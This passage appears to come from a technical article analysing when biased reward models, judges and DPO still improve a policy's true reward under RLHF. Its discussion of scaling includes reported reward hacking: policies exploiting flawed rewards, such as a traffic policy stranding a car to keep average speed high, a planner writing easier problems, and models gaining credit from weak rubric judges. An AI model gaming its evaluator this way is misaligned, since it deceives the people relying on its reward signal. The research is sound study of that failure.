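Each answer's probability changes in proportion to its fitted rating. With α = 0.1, the example policy multiplies A's probability by about 0.95 and B's by about 1.05, and leaves C's almost unchanged. The natural gradient would make the same change with the true rewards, even though C is the worst answer. The policy has only one parameter and cannot use it to lower C's probability at θ = 0, so C's low reward does not affect the step.

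Kakade tested the natural gradient on Tetris, with a policy based on a linear combination of features such as column heights and the number of holes. The ordinary gradient performed poorly. Another method, which estimates the values of actions and then switches to the actions with the highest estimated values, improved impressively at first, but then its performance collapsed for reasons Kakade could not explain. The natural gradient improved somewhat more slowly but did not collapse.

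### Exact at one policy only

The score vectors change whenever the policy does. At θ = −0.5, the example policy outputs A, B and C with probabilities 0.186, 0.506 and 0.307, and their scores are 1.32, −0.68 and 0.32. C's score is no longer zero, so the policy can now act on the evaluator's 50-point error.

| Evaluator | Ratings of A, B, C | Update at θ = 0 | Update at θ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
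| True reward | 1, 2, 0 | −0.33 | −0.44 |
| Compatible fit from θ = 0, not refitted | −0.5, 0.5, 0 | −0.33 | −0.30 |
| Wildly wrong | 6, 7, 50 | −0.33 | +3.98 |

The wildly wrong evaluator now gives an update nine times as large as the true one, in the opposite direction. Its update changes sign much earlier, at about θ = −0.034. A policy that starts at θ = 0 and follows this evaluator in small steps stops at that point, with an average true reward of 1.01. Following the true reward would have raised that average towards 2. A single step with a learning rate of 0.1 covers nearly all of the range in which the evaluator helps.

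The old compatible fit does better. Its update at θ = −0.5 is too small, but it has the right sign there and at every other value of θ, so it would lead this policy to the best answer even without refitting. The theorem doesn't guarantee this. Refitting at θ = −0.5 gives w = −0.75 and restores the exact update of −0.44.

Because the correct fit for the critic changes with the policy, Konda and Tsitsiklis train the critic on a faster schedule, with the ratio of the policy's step size to the critic's shrinking towards zero. The critic then stays close to the correct fit as the policy slowly changes. A frozen reward model cannot adjust in this way. Under their assumptions, the true gradient comes arbitrarily close to zero again and again during training if the critic learns from complete returns. With a bootstrapping critic, it falls below any chosen threshold if λ is close enough to 1.

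### What happens when a policy treats different situations alike

The policy may also be unable to act on differences between situations, as well as between answers. Suppose it must respond identically to two equally common prompts, and the evaluator overrates an answer by 1 on the first prompt and underrates it by 1 on the second. Any parameter change shifts the answer's probability equally on both prompts, so the errors cancel.

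Russo (2020) worked out the consequences for whole training runs in *Approximation Benefits of Policy Gradient Methods with Aggregated States*. He divides the states of a decision problem into groups and requires the policy to use the same action probabilities throughout a group. The critic also gives each action one value per group. These values are wrong for most individual states. But if the trainer fits them by least squares, weighting each state by how often the current policy visits it, they are an orthogonal projection of the true values, so the critic gives the exact gradient in every direction the policy can move.

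Russo's result is unusual in that it also covers where training ends. Let ε be the largest difference between the true values of the same action in two states of one group. At any policy where the gradient offers no further improvement, the average reward per decision is at most 2ε below that of the best policy, including policies that can tell the states apart. (The paper's abstract gives the bound as ε, but the theorem and its proof give 2ε.)

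He compares this with approximate policy iteration, which fits the same kind of critic and then switches every group to the action with the highest fitted value. On one family of problems, this method's loss per decision stays at or above roughly

γε / (4(1 − γ)),

where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99 that is about 25ε. Below γ = 8/9 the formula gives less than 2ε, so for short horizons the two bounds don't show that either method is better.

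In Russo's simulation of such a problem, with 200 states, policy iteration found an optimal policy at the second iteration. Its policies then got worse, and it ended up alternating between two bad ones, while gradient ascent converged to the optimum. The critic was off by only ε/2 in each state, but that was enough to change which of two actions policy iteration chose. Because it switched completely to the chosen action, the losses built up over many later decisions.

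Russo proves that policy iteration becomes a policy gradient method if it weights the critic's errors by the current policy's visits and moves only part of the way towards the new policy at each iteration. The weighting alone is not enough. In a second simulated problem, policy iteration with on-policy weights still cycled between bad policies when it switched fully to the new policy each time. The ratings 6, 7 and 50 fail for a similar reason. They are safe only near the policy at which their errors cancel.

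The bound assumes that the starting states include some from every group, and it does not cover how long training takes. It also assumes the policy can change its behaviour in one group without affecting the others, which is not true of neural networks in general. Most importantly for RLHF, the result concerns a crude critic fitted to true rewards, so it does not extend to a crude reward model.

### Deterministic policies and reused answers

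Some policies output a single action, such as the torque for a robot's joint, instead of sampling one. The trainer then improves the policy by following the slope of the critic's value with respect to the action. *Compatible Value Gradients for Reinforcement Learning of Continuous Deep Policies* (Balduzzi and Ghifary, 2015) sets out the compatibility conditions for this case. The critic's slope at the chosen action must be linear in the policy's derivatives, and the critic's weights must minimise the squared error in that slope, however large the error in the value itself.

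Standard training fits the critic's values rather than its slopes. Saglam and Kalogerias (2024) note in *Compatible Gradient Approximations for Actor-Critic Algorithms* that a function can match any finite number of observed values perfectly and still have arbitrarily wrong slopes, so the update may not even point in a direction that increases the true value. They instead estimate the slope from the critic's values at the chosen action and at a randomly perturbed one nearby. The gradient error then depends on the critic's value error, which training reduces. *Distributions as Actions* (2025) extends the conditions for deterministic policies to policies that treat the parameters of a probability distribution as the action.

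Methods such as PPO take several update steps on answers from a slightly older policy. They maximise a surrogate objective, which uses the old policy's data to estimate how well the new policy would do. *Compatible features for Monotonic Policy Improvement* (Tomczak, Munoz de Cote and colleagues, 2019) extends the theorem to this case. One version uses the new policy's score vectors as features and weights each squared error by the answer's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, which makes the fit most accurate on the answers that the new policy favours.

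They tested this version on a small chain-shaped problem with a two-parameter policy. An ordinary linear critic gave a biased gradient however many runs they used, even when trained on the exact true values. The compatible critic's gradient was unbiased and slightly less noisy. The theorem does not cover PPO's clipping, and it applies to the surrogate's gradient, which matches the true reward's gradient only while the two policies are close.

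### Why neural critics rarely qualify

*All-Action Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) calls the compatibility condition "rather stringent" and hard to satisfy outside the linear case. Konda and Tsitsiklis had in mind a policy with far fewer parameters than states, which would make the projection much simpler than the full value function. A compatible critic for a language model with 7 billion parameters would need 7 billion weights, and each rating would require differentiating through the policy. Balduzzi and Ghifary object that, for deep deterministic policies, the compatible features tie the critic to the internal structure of the policy network, and the trainer cannot update the critic's weights by ordinary backpropagation.

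Developers use ordinary neural networks instead, and these can still come close. Suppose a neural critic has reached a minimum of its squared error on the current policy's data. Its error is then orthogonal to the derivatives of its own output with respect to its own weights. Any part of the policy's score vectors that lies in the span of those derivatives therefore contributes no bias. If s⊥ is the part that lies outside, the bias is E[s⊥ e], and its length is at most

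√E[‖s⊥‖²] × √E[e²].

A critic with small errors, or one whose features cover most of what the policy can change, gives a nearly exact update. The same reasoning applies to a language model's critic when λ is below 1 and the critic's errors reach the update. *Characterizing the Gap Between Actor-Critic and Policy Gradient* (2021) derives the general difference between the actor-critic update and the policy gradient, and proposes a correction that reduces it.

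The bound depends on a fit to true returns on current data, which preference-trained reward models and off-the-shelf judges usually lack.

### More parameters leave fewer harmless errors

In the three-answer example, the policy is protected largely because it has only one parameter. If it instead has one parameter per answer, with all three probabilities still at 1/3, the true gradient is (0, 0.33, −0.33), which raises B and lowers C. The ratings 6, 7 and 50 produce an update of (−5, −4.67, 9.67), which raises C and lowers both better answers. The evaluator and the policy's behaviour are the same as before. The only difference is that the policy can now change C's probability separately, so it can act on the error in C's rating.

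With n possible answers to a prompt, an error is a list of n numbers. If the policy's parameters can change the answer probabilities in k independent directions, the harmless errors form a space of dimension n − k. In the three-answer example, the one-parameter policy has k = 1, which leaves two dimensions, spanned by errors that are equal on every answer and errors on C alone. With one parameter per answer, k is 2 and only the equal errors remain harmless. Adding parameters to a policy without changing its probabilities can remove errors from the harmless set but never add any. An evaluator whose errors are harmless to a small policy may therefore harm a larger one that starts with the same probabilities.

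Larger language models may for this reason be more exposed to a wrong evaluator, but this is an inference that has not been established. A language model has far more possible answers than parameters, so the space of harmless errors stays enormous at any model size. Extra parameters also enlarge the true gradient, because they let the policy make more distinctions that the evaluator gets right.

Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) come closest to a proof in *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*. They train a model to translate planning problems into a formal language and reward it when a solver can execute the result. The model can exploit this by writing a problem that is easier than the original. They define a hacking gradient as the part of the reward's gradient that correctness does not explain, and show that the largest gain from a small step of fixed length grows with the square root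 of the number of parameters. But the square root follows almost directly from their assumption that this gradient is spread evenly over all parameters, since a random vector with P entries of typical size σ has length about σ√P. Real errors may instead be concentrated in a few directions that a small model already has.

The clearest experimental support comes from small control tasks and games. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) trained policies on nine flawed rewards and varied network size by two to four orders of magnitude. As the networks grew, the true reward fell in five of the nine cases, suddenly in four of them. In one of the five, a traffic task, the flawed reward was the average speed of traffic and the true aim was a short commute. Small policies let a car merge onto the motorway, but larger ones stopped it on the slip road, which kept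 the other cars moving fast and left its passengers stranded. Rounding the policy's actions less coarsely in this task also lowered the true reward, while the flawed reward stayed about the same.

In another of the nine cases, which used a flawed reward for an Atari game, larger networks did better on the true reward too. Pan and colleagues enlarged the critic along with the policy, so the policy's size may not account for the whole effect.

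Results for language models point in different directions:

- *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gained less from the same reward model, but the gap between the reward model's ratings and the stand-in for the truth was almost the same for both.
- *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical questions with a weak judge. Among the rubric criteria for which the judge newly gave credit, the share that a panel of stronger models marked as wrong rose by about 25 percentage points at every size.
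- *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found less hacking in larger models that answer questions about images. The rate fell from 42.6% at 2 billion parameters to 18.3% at 32 billion.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of parameter count. A larger pretrained model also starts out more capable, so it may be able to get a high rating legitimately where a smaller one cannot. Even the smallest of these policies has over a billion parameters, which is probably enough to control the length, tone and format of its answers, so it could already act on the errors that judges make most often.

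## Check whether preference-trained reward models meet the conditions

An ordinary RLHF reward model usually meets none of the conditions of the compatibility theorem. Its features are not the policy's score vectors, its data come from older policies, its loss is logistic instead of squared, and its developers have no true rewards to fit it to. Any of these failures can leave a bias E[s e] in the update. A similar theorem holds for comparisons, but it concerns how often the policy's answers win rather than how good they are.

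### Features, data, loss and target

Developers usually build a reward model by replacing a language model's next-token prediction layer with a linear layer that maps the last hidden state to a single number, as *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes. Training constrains how the reward model's errors correlate with the derivatives of its ratings with respect to its own parameters. For the linear layer's weights, these derivatives are the entries of the hidden state. Training does not constrain how the errors correlate with the policy's score vectors in the same way. If the hidden state contains no information about whether a citation is real, the reward model can't rate real citations above invented ones, however many comparisons it trains on. These errors bias the update if the policy can change how often it invents citations.

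The comparisons also tend to come from an older policy, often the one that reinforcement learning starts from. An answer that the old policy gave once in 10,000 samples has almost no influence on the fit. If the current policy gives it one time in ten, its error gets a thousand times as much weight in E[s e] as it would under the old policy. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that if the reward model is too simple to represent people's preferences exactly, the estimated policy gradient is generally wrong after the first update, even with unlimited comparisons. A reward model that could represent those preferences would learn them from any policy that gives every answer some probability, as language models do, but it might need an enormous number of comparisons.

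The effect of the loss is easiest to see with pairs. For two answers y and y′ drawn independently from the policy,

E[s e] = ½ E[(s(y) − s(y′)) (e(y) − e(y′))],

so the bias depends on errors in the reward gap between answers. The logistic loss of the Bradley–Terry model instead measures errors in the preference probability. Write σ for the logistic function. If the true gap is 8 and the reward model makes it 4, the probability is off by σ(8) − σ(4) = 0.018. A true gap of 0.5 that the model rates at 0.43 produces nearly the same error in probability. The fit therefore treats a reward error of 4 and one of 0.07 as about equally serious, and balancing its probability errors does not balance its reward errors.

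Common additions to the loss distort the gaps further. The reward models in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) use label smoothing, which treats every comparison as having a 5% chance of being mislabeled. When everyone shares a preference, the best prediction is then 95%, which corresponds to a rating gap of 2.9 however large the true gap is.

Finally, comparisons do not reveal the true reward. If people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, an ideal fit recovers the reward behind those choices up to a constant, as *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) notes. Real choices may not follow the model. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar proved in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) that the fit then gives the closest Bradley–Terry model. Closeness is measured by the KL divergence between actual and predicted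 preferences, weighted by how often the dataset compares each pair. Showing annotators a different mix of pairs can therefore change the fitted rewards even if the annotators' preferences stay the same.

A reward model that fit people's choices perfectly would still reproduce whatever is wrong with those choices. If annotators favour confident answers and r* gives confidence no extra reward, that whole preference becomes part of e, and better features, newer data or another loss will not remove it.

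### An exact update from comparisons

Let p(y, y′) be the probability that annotators prefer y to y′, with both answers drawn independently from the current policy. Take a Bradley–Terry model that is linear in the score vectors:

r̂(y) = w · s(y), p̂(y, y′) = σ(w · (s(y) − s(y′))).

The trainer fits w by minimising the expected logistic loss. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to w is zero, which gives

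E[(p(y, y′) − p̂(y, y′)) (s(y) − s(y′))] = 0.

The error in the preference probability is thus orthogonal to the score differences. The policy update multiplies ratings by single score vectors, so the proof needs one more step, which comes from antisymmetry. Write d(y, y′) for p(y, y′) − p̂(y, y′). If y beats y′ with probability p, then y′ beats y with probability 1 − p, and the same is true of the predictions, so d(y′, y) = −d(y, y′). Because the two answers come from the same distribution, swapping their names leaves any expectation unchanged:

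E[d(y, y′) s(y′)] = E[d(y′, y) s(y)] = −E[d(y, y′) s(y)].

The condition above therefore becomes 2 E[d(y, y′) s(y)] = 0, or

E[s(y) p̂(y, y′)] = E[s(y) p(y, y′)].

Averaging p(y, y′) over y′ gives W(y), the probability that y beats a random answer from the current policy. The right-hand side is then E[s W], the policy gradient with the win rate as the reward. A trainer who uses the model's predicted win rates as ratings gets this gradient exactly. The derivation does not assume that the Bradley–Terry model is true.

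The three-answer policy from the previous section can serve as a test. At θ = 0 it gives A, B and C equally often, and their score vectors are 1, −1 and 0, respectively. Suppose annotators prefer B to A, C to B, and A to C. No set of ratings can reproduce this cycle. The fit has w = −0.20, and its predictions are far off for every pair.

| Pair | Actual preference | Fitted preference |
|---|---|---|
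| A over B | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| A over C | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| C over B | 0.70 | 0.45 |

If a tie against an identical answer counts as half a win, A and B have actual win rates of 0.43 and 0.53 and fitted win rates of 0.45 and 0.55. The difference is 0.10 in both cases, so both updates are −0.10/3 = −0.033.

*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) proved the corresponding result for observed comparisons. If each sampled answer's rating is its average result against the other samples, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the expected update is the gradient of the win rate against a frozen copy of the current policy. The copy has to be frozen because a policy's win rate against itself is always one half. The derivation above combines this idea with the compatibility theorem to cover a fitted model.

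The exact result requires the predicted win rates, not the raw ratings w · s(y) that RLHF normally uses. In the example, the raw ratings give an update of −0.135, which has the right sign but is four times too large. The factor of four is typical when rating gaps are small, because the logistic function has a slope of 1/4 at zero. With larger gaps and more parameters, the direction can be wrong too. However, a small step of the parameters along w itself never lowers the win rate. With u = w · (s(y) − s(y′)),

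w · E[s W] = ½ E[u (σ(u) − ½)],

and u and σ(u) − ½ always have the same sign.

The result also assumes that the loss has a minimum. It has none if the score vectors predict every preference perfectly, because the loss then keeps falling as w grows. A squared loss avoids this problem. *Generalized Preference Optimization* shows that a squared-loss fit makes the ratings equal, up to a constant, to win rates against the policy that generated the data. This holds without any assumption about the form of people's preferences.

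There is no such guarantee for an arbitrary neural network trained on comparisons, and replacing real comparisons with its predictions can fail. Yu tried two methods in which a learned model supplied the advantage, and neither worked. The version that worked kept the observed comparisons and subtracted a learned prediction based only on the states before the actions. That prediction is a baseline, so subtracting it can't bias the update.

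### Winning more often is not the same as scoring higher

A win counts the same whether the answer is slightly or vastly better. In Yu's example, one action always earns 0, and another earns 1 with probability 0.9 and −20 otherwise. The second wins 90% of the time, so the comparison update favours it, although its average reward is −1.1.

Maximising average reward and maximising win rate can conflict even when rewards are fixed and the Bradley–Terry model is exactly true. Suppose a policy faces four equally common prompts, each with two equally likely answers, and raising one parameter makes the first answer more likely on all four. On one prompt the first answer is 10 points better, and on each of the other three it is 1 point worse. Raising the parameter increases the average reward, since 10 is more than 3. But annotators prefer the first answer almost 100% of the time on the one prompt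 and 27% on the other three. Relative to an even split, the gain is 0.50 and the loss is 3 × 0.23 = 0.69, so the win-rate update lowers the parameter. If the 10-point gap separates a safe drug dose from a dangerous one, the win rate is the wrong thing to maximise.

Ordinary RLHF keeps the size of the rating gap between answers. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) shows that, under the Bradley–Terry model, RLHF maximises the logit of the win probability, log(p/(1 − p)), which equals the rating gap and has no upper limit. This preserves the 10-point difference as long as the fitted gap is accurate, but comparisons are least informative about large gaps. Telling a gap of 8 from a gap of 4 requires enough comparisons to distinguish people choosing the worse answer once in 3,000 times from once in 56.

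A higher win rate at every update doesn't guarantee a good final policy either. In the cyclic example, a policy could move from A to B to C and back to A, beating its predecessor each time.

### What DPO fits

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy without a separate reward model. It treats β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) as the policy's rating of an answer y and minimises the logistic loss on the comparisons. The result would be the same as fitting an accurate reward model and then maximising its ratings with a KL penalty of weight β if the policy could represent every possible distribution over answers, but language models can't do this because they have far fewer parameters than there are possible answers.

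*Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO instead finds the closest match to the true reward among the ratings that some setting of the policy's parameters can produce, weighting each pair by its number of comparisons in the dataset. Pukdee and colleagues' result for reward models has the same form, but without the restriction to ratings the policy can produce.

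When β is large, the policy stays close to its starting parameters θ₀, and its rating of an answer is approximately β s(y) · (θ − θ₀). This gives a Bradley–Terry model that is linear in the score vectors, with w = β(θ − θ₀). If both answers in each pair are independent samples from the starting policy, the derivation above applies to DPO, so DPO moves the parameters along w and raises the win rate. This improvement is not guaranteed for other pairs.

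Gopalan and colleagues show how badly this can go with the three-answer policy and true rewards of 1 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C. Annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and the supply of comparisons is unlimited. If nearly all comparisons are between A and C, DPO trains the policy to favour A over C. The policy can do this only by raising its single parameter, θ, which also makes B, the best answer, less likely. The table gives the results for β = 10.

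| Training | Final θ | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.000 |
| RLHF with the true reward | −0.053 | 1.018 |
| DPO, all three pairs equally common | −0.043 | 1.014 |
| DPO, 80% of comparisons between A and C | 0.031 | 0.990 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons between A and C | 0.100 | 0.968 |

If comparisons between A and C make up more than about 65% of the data and the other two pairs are equally common, DPO leaves the policy favouring A over B and getting less reward than when it started. This happens even though every label is sampled from people's actual preferences.

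RLHF with the true reward cannot lower the average reward. The starting policy pays no KL penalty, so a policy that beats it on reward minus penalty must earn at least as much reward. Gopalan and colleagues show that for large β this kind of RLHF takes the step

θ = θ₀ + (1/β) F⁻¹ E[s r*],

which is a natural-gradient step. The expectation is over the policy's own answers, so the mix of pairs in the dataset doesn't matter.

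This comparison assumes that RLHF has learned the reward accurately. A reward model with a separate rating for each of the three answers would do so here, regardless of how often each pair appears in the data. A reward model that is too simple would make errors that depend on those frequencies and pass them on to the policy. RLHF's advantage is that the reward model can represent distinctions the policy cannot, so it can fit the preference for A over C without changing θ.

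The formula implies that two rewards produce the same step exactly when their difference δ satisfies E[s δ] = 0. These differences are the harmless errors of the previous section. Rewards that produce the same step form a class, and the true rewards (1, 2, 0), the compatible fit (−0.5, 0.5, 0) and the badly wrong ratings (6, 7, 50) all belong to the same one. Gopalan and colleagues also prove that each class contains exactly one set of ratings that DPO can express in the large-β approximation, and that this set has the smallest mean square in the class. In the example, this set is the compatible fit, but an unbalanced dataset leads DPO to ratings in a different class.

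### Adding the missing ratings back

AuxDPO, the remedy that Gopalan and colleagues propose, adds a free number δ(y) to the policy's rating of each answer, subject to E[s δ] = 0. These numbers can account for preferences that the policy cannot express, and the constraint prevents them from taking over anything that should change the policy. In the example, the true rewards split into

(1, 2, 0) = (−0.5, 0.5, 0) + (1.5, 1.5, 0).

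The second part fits the preference for A over C, so θ can fit the preference for B over A. All three preferences now fit exactly, so the number of comparisons of each pair no longer matters, and θ ends up at −0.05, close to the RLHF solution.

In practice, AuxDPO trains an extra number for each answer in each comparison, and replaces the constraint with a penalty on the average of s δ over the dataset. That average estimates E[s δ] only if the answers come from the starting policy. Not all of Gopalan and colleagues' experiments met this condition. For MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, they made comparisons by pairing the correct option with a wrong one.

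AuxDPO still did better than DPO. Llama 3.1 8B answered 25.4% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly before training. After training on comparisons from the same test, with separate questions held out, it reached 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. After training on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, it reached 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. Gopalan and colleagues also measured how often each model gave the better of two answers a higher probability. AuxDPO improved this more than DPO did in all twelve combinations of model, test and training data.

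AuxDPO also had a clear advantage when only the last layer or a small adapter was trained, which would be expected if the benefit comes from making up for what the policy cannot express. But the extra numbers could also help by absorbing mislabelled comparisons. The experiments did not include RLHF with a separate reward model, so they don't show whether AuxDPO reaches the solution it is designed to reach.

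### Choosing pairs to match the policy gradient

Another way to repair the logistic loss is to change which answers people compare. To first order,

σ(Δ*) − σ(Δ̂) ≈ σ′(Δ̂) (Δ* − Δ̂),

where Δ* is the true reward gap, Δ̂ the fitted one and σ′ the slope of the logistic function. The slope is 0.25 for a gap of 0 and 0.018 for a gap of 4, so the loss gives reward errors on the second kind of pair only a fourteenth of the weight. Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, cancel the slope by collecting more of the pairs that it suppresses. Since

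1/σ′(Δ̂) = 2 + exp(Δ̂) + exp(−Δ̂),

they draw some pairs from the policy as usual. For the rest, they draw one answer from a version of the policy tilted towards answers it rates highly and the other from a version tilted the opposite way. In the right proportions, the DPO gradient then matches the gradient of the true reward minus the KL penalty, up to a second-order error. This gives the gradient of the reward and not of the win rate, but only if the Bradley–Terry model is true.

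Feng and colleagues tested a simplified version of their sampling method on Llama 3.1 8B, with a strong reward model in place of annotators. In a second round of DPO, ordinary sampling ended with an average reward of −10.16 and a KL divergence of 35.2 from the reference policy, while their method reached −9.80 with a divergence of 25.0. When they collected new comparisons at every training step, ordinary sampling and their method ended with almost equal rewards, −4.96 and −4.88, but with divergences of 21.5 and 15.4. Their method used about 1.5 times as much computation to generate the pairs and the same number of labels per pair.

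A developer who already knows the rewards can change how much each pair counts instead of changing the pairs. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning and preference training both move the policy along score differences, s(y) − s(y′), and differ only in the number that multiplies each difference. In reinforcement learning, that number is the reward gap. The paper's method weights each comparison by its reward gap to bring preference training closer to reinforcement learning, though the paper presents this as a motivation, not a guarantee.

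In *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, Zhang and Ying (2024) avoid fitting a reward model. They perturb the policy's parameters slightly, ask people to compare the results with those of the original policy, and convert the preferences into an estimated difference in value. They average over many perturbations to estimate the policy gradient. Part of their error bound grows with the square of the number of parameters, so it guarantees little for a language model with billions of them.

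### Refitting the reward model as the policy changes

Ackermann and colleagues correct for old data without collecting new labels. They weight each comparison by how much more likely its two answers have become under the current policy, refit the reward model, and continue training. On a summarisation task, as scored by a stronger reward model, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time with standard PPO and 73.6% with two refits. On a chatbot task with Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the win rate rose less, from 66.1% to 69.5%.

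The weighting may not be the main reason for these gains. Probability ratios for whole answers vary so much that Ackermann and colleagues raise them to the power 0.001, which turns a ratio of a million into 1.014. At each refit they also reset the KL penalty's reference to the latest policy. In a test with one random seed, standard PPO scored 59.6%. Resetting the reference while keeping the old reward model raised the score to 67.5%, and the full method reached 68.6% with one refit and 71.7% with two.

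Several other methods update the reward model during training:

- R2M, from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), gives the reward model the policy's current hidden states as an extra input. This brings its features somewhat closer to the score vectors, since the score vector for a language model's output layer is built from those hidden states and the errors in its token predictions.
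- SAVE, from *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), improves the reward model using the policy's new answers and the reward model's own ratings of them.
- DIAL, from *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025), keeps adapting a reward model trained on older answers to the current policy's answers. In its experiments, PPO learned faster and reached a higher true reward.
- *Cooper* (2025) updates the policy and reward model in the same training step and shows the reward model a reference answer when it rates.

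Fresh answers fix the mismatch in the data, but they don't supply the true reward. R2M and SAVE need only prompts during reinforcement learning, so they add no new information about what people prefer. The danger is clearest in a simple baseline that SAVE was compared against. This baseline trains the reward model to prefer the highest-rated answer to each prompt over the lowest-rated one. If the top answer ranks highest because the reward model overrates it, this training makes the error worse. Cooper's reference answers bring in outside information, but only for tasks where someone already knows a good answer.

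*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) comes closer to the theorem's conditions by collecting new preference labels from a simulator as the policy changes. It alternates between updating the reward model on these labels and updating the policy. This did better than both RLHF on a fixed dataset and updating the policy on the new labels without a reward model. But labels on current answers were not enough to keep training stable. Earlier methods of this kind improved for a while and then collapsed, and the new one avoided this only after a small change to the policy's update rule.

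## Check whether a biased update still raises the true reward

Preference-trained reward models and LLM judges usually give a biased update, but the update still improves the policy if it points less than 90 degrees away from the gradient of the true reward and the step is short enough.

### The inner-product test

Write g = E[s r*] for the true policy gradient and b = E[s e] for the bias, so that the evaluator's expected update is g + b. A small step α(g + b) changes the true reward by approximately

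α g · (g + b) = α (‖g‖² + g · b).

The step helps if this number is positive. Since g · b is never below −‖g‖ ‖b‖,

g · (g + b) ≥ ‖g‖ (‖g‖ − ‖b‖).

A bias shorter than the true gradient cannot reverse the update, whichever way the bias points. If the bias is c times as long as the gradient, with c below 1, the cosine of the angle between the update and the gradient is at least √(1 − c²). This lower bound is 0.87 for c = 0.5 and 0.44 for c = 0.9.

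A bias longer than the gradient may be harmless too. An evaluator that multiplies every true reward by 10 has a bias nine times as long as the gradient, and its update points in exactly the right direction. Whether the update raises the true reward depends on the sign and size of g · b. *All-Action Policy Gradient Methods* notes that a critic's bias can speed up or slow down learning, depending on the sign of the bias's inner product with the true gradient. The theorem behind that remark assumes that expected reward is a smooth, concave function of the parameters, which is rarely true of a softmax policy, but the first-order formula above does not need concavity.

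How small the step has to be depends on how fast the true gradient changes. If it changes by at most L times the distance the parameters move, a step αu raises the true reward by at least

α g · u − ½ L α² ‖u‖²,

which is positive as long as α is below 2 g · u / (L ‖u‖²). An update almost perpendicular to the true gradient therefore helps only for tiny steps. *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) applies the same bound to two training losses and adds a warning: a positive inner product with the gradient of a substitute objective guarantees progress on the substitute, not on the reward.

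### An evaluator with the wrong favourite

Suppose a policy with one parameter per answer gives a wrong answer half the time, a correct one 30% of the time and a partly correct one 20% of the time. The evaluator rates the partly correct answer higher than the correct one. Each gradient entry in the table is the answer's probability times the amount by which its reward or rating exceeds the policy's average. That average is 0.4 for the true reward and 0.46 for the ratings.

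| Answer | Probability | True reward | Rating | True gradient | Evaluator's update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.200 | −0.130 |
| Correct | 0.3 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.180 | 0.042 |
| Partly correct | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.020 | 0.088 |

The inner product of the last two columns is about 0.035, so a small step raises the true reward by about that much per unit of the learning rate α. The cosine between the columns is 0.81. The bias is only 63% as long as the true gradient, so it could not make a small step lower the true reward, whatever its direction. With the true rewards, a step at the same learning rate would gain 0.073 per unit of α, so the evaluator's errors roughly halve the speed of learning.

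### The covariance test

For a natural-gradient step, the test reduces to a covariance. As Kakade showed, such a step changes each answer's probability in proportion to its fitted rating. With a separate parameter for every answer, the fitted ratings are the evaluator's own, up to a constant. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) notes that the policy then follows the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory:

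dπ(y)/dt = π(y) (r̂(y) − E[r̂]).

Multiplying by r*(y) and summing over answers gives the rate at which the true reward changes:

dE[r*]/dt = Σ π(y) (r̂(y) − E[r̂]) r*(y) = Cov(r*, r̂).

The true reward rises if answers with above-average ratings tend to have above-average true rewards, weighting each answer by how often the policy gives it. In the example, E[r* r̂] is 0.27 and the product of the two averages is 0.184, so the covariance is +0.086 and the true reward rises.

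The covariance is also a sum over pairs of answers. Each pair contributes the product of the two probabilities, the true reward gap and the rating gap.

| Pair | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Wrong and correct | +0.060 |
| Wrong and partly correct | +0.035 |
| Correct and partly correct | −0.009 |

The evaluator misranks one of the three pairs, but that pair has the smallest probabilities and the smallest rating gap, so it subtracts less than a tenth of what the other two add.

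For a step of finite size η, *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives the corresponding rule, which multiplies each probability by exp(η r̂) and rescales the results to sum to 1. With η = 0.1, the true reward in the example rises from 0.400 to 0.409, as the covariance predicts. With η = 1, it rises to 0.481, slightly less than the predicted 0.486. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which is exact for steps of any size. It equates the change in the average of a fixed trait, here the true reward, with the covariance between that trait and the factor by which the update multiplies each answer's probability. The covariance changes as the policy does. If training on these ratings continues long enough, the covariance turns negative and the partly correct answer takes over.

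### The optimiser can change the sign

With one parameter per answer, the inner product for an ordinary gradient step is

Σ π(y)² (r*(y) − E[r*]) (r̂(y) − E[r̂]).

The inner product uses the covariance formula with squared probabilities, so common answers count for more, and the two tests can disagree. For example, the toy policy gives a correct answer with probability 0.3, a confident wrong one with 0.2 and a hedged wrong one with 0.5. If the evaluator overrates the hedged answer by 1.35, the covariance is +0.0075 but the inner product is −0.015, so a natural-gradient step would raise the true reward and an ordinary gradient step would lower it.

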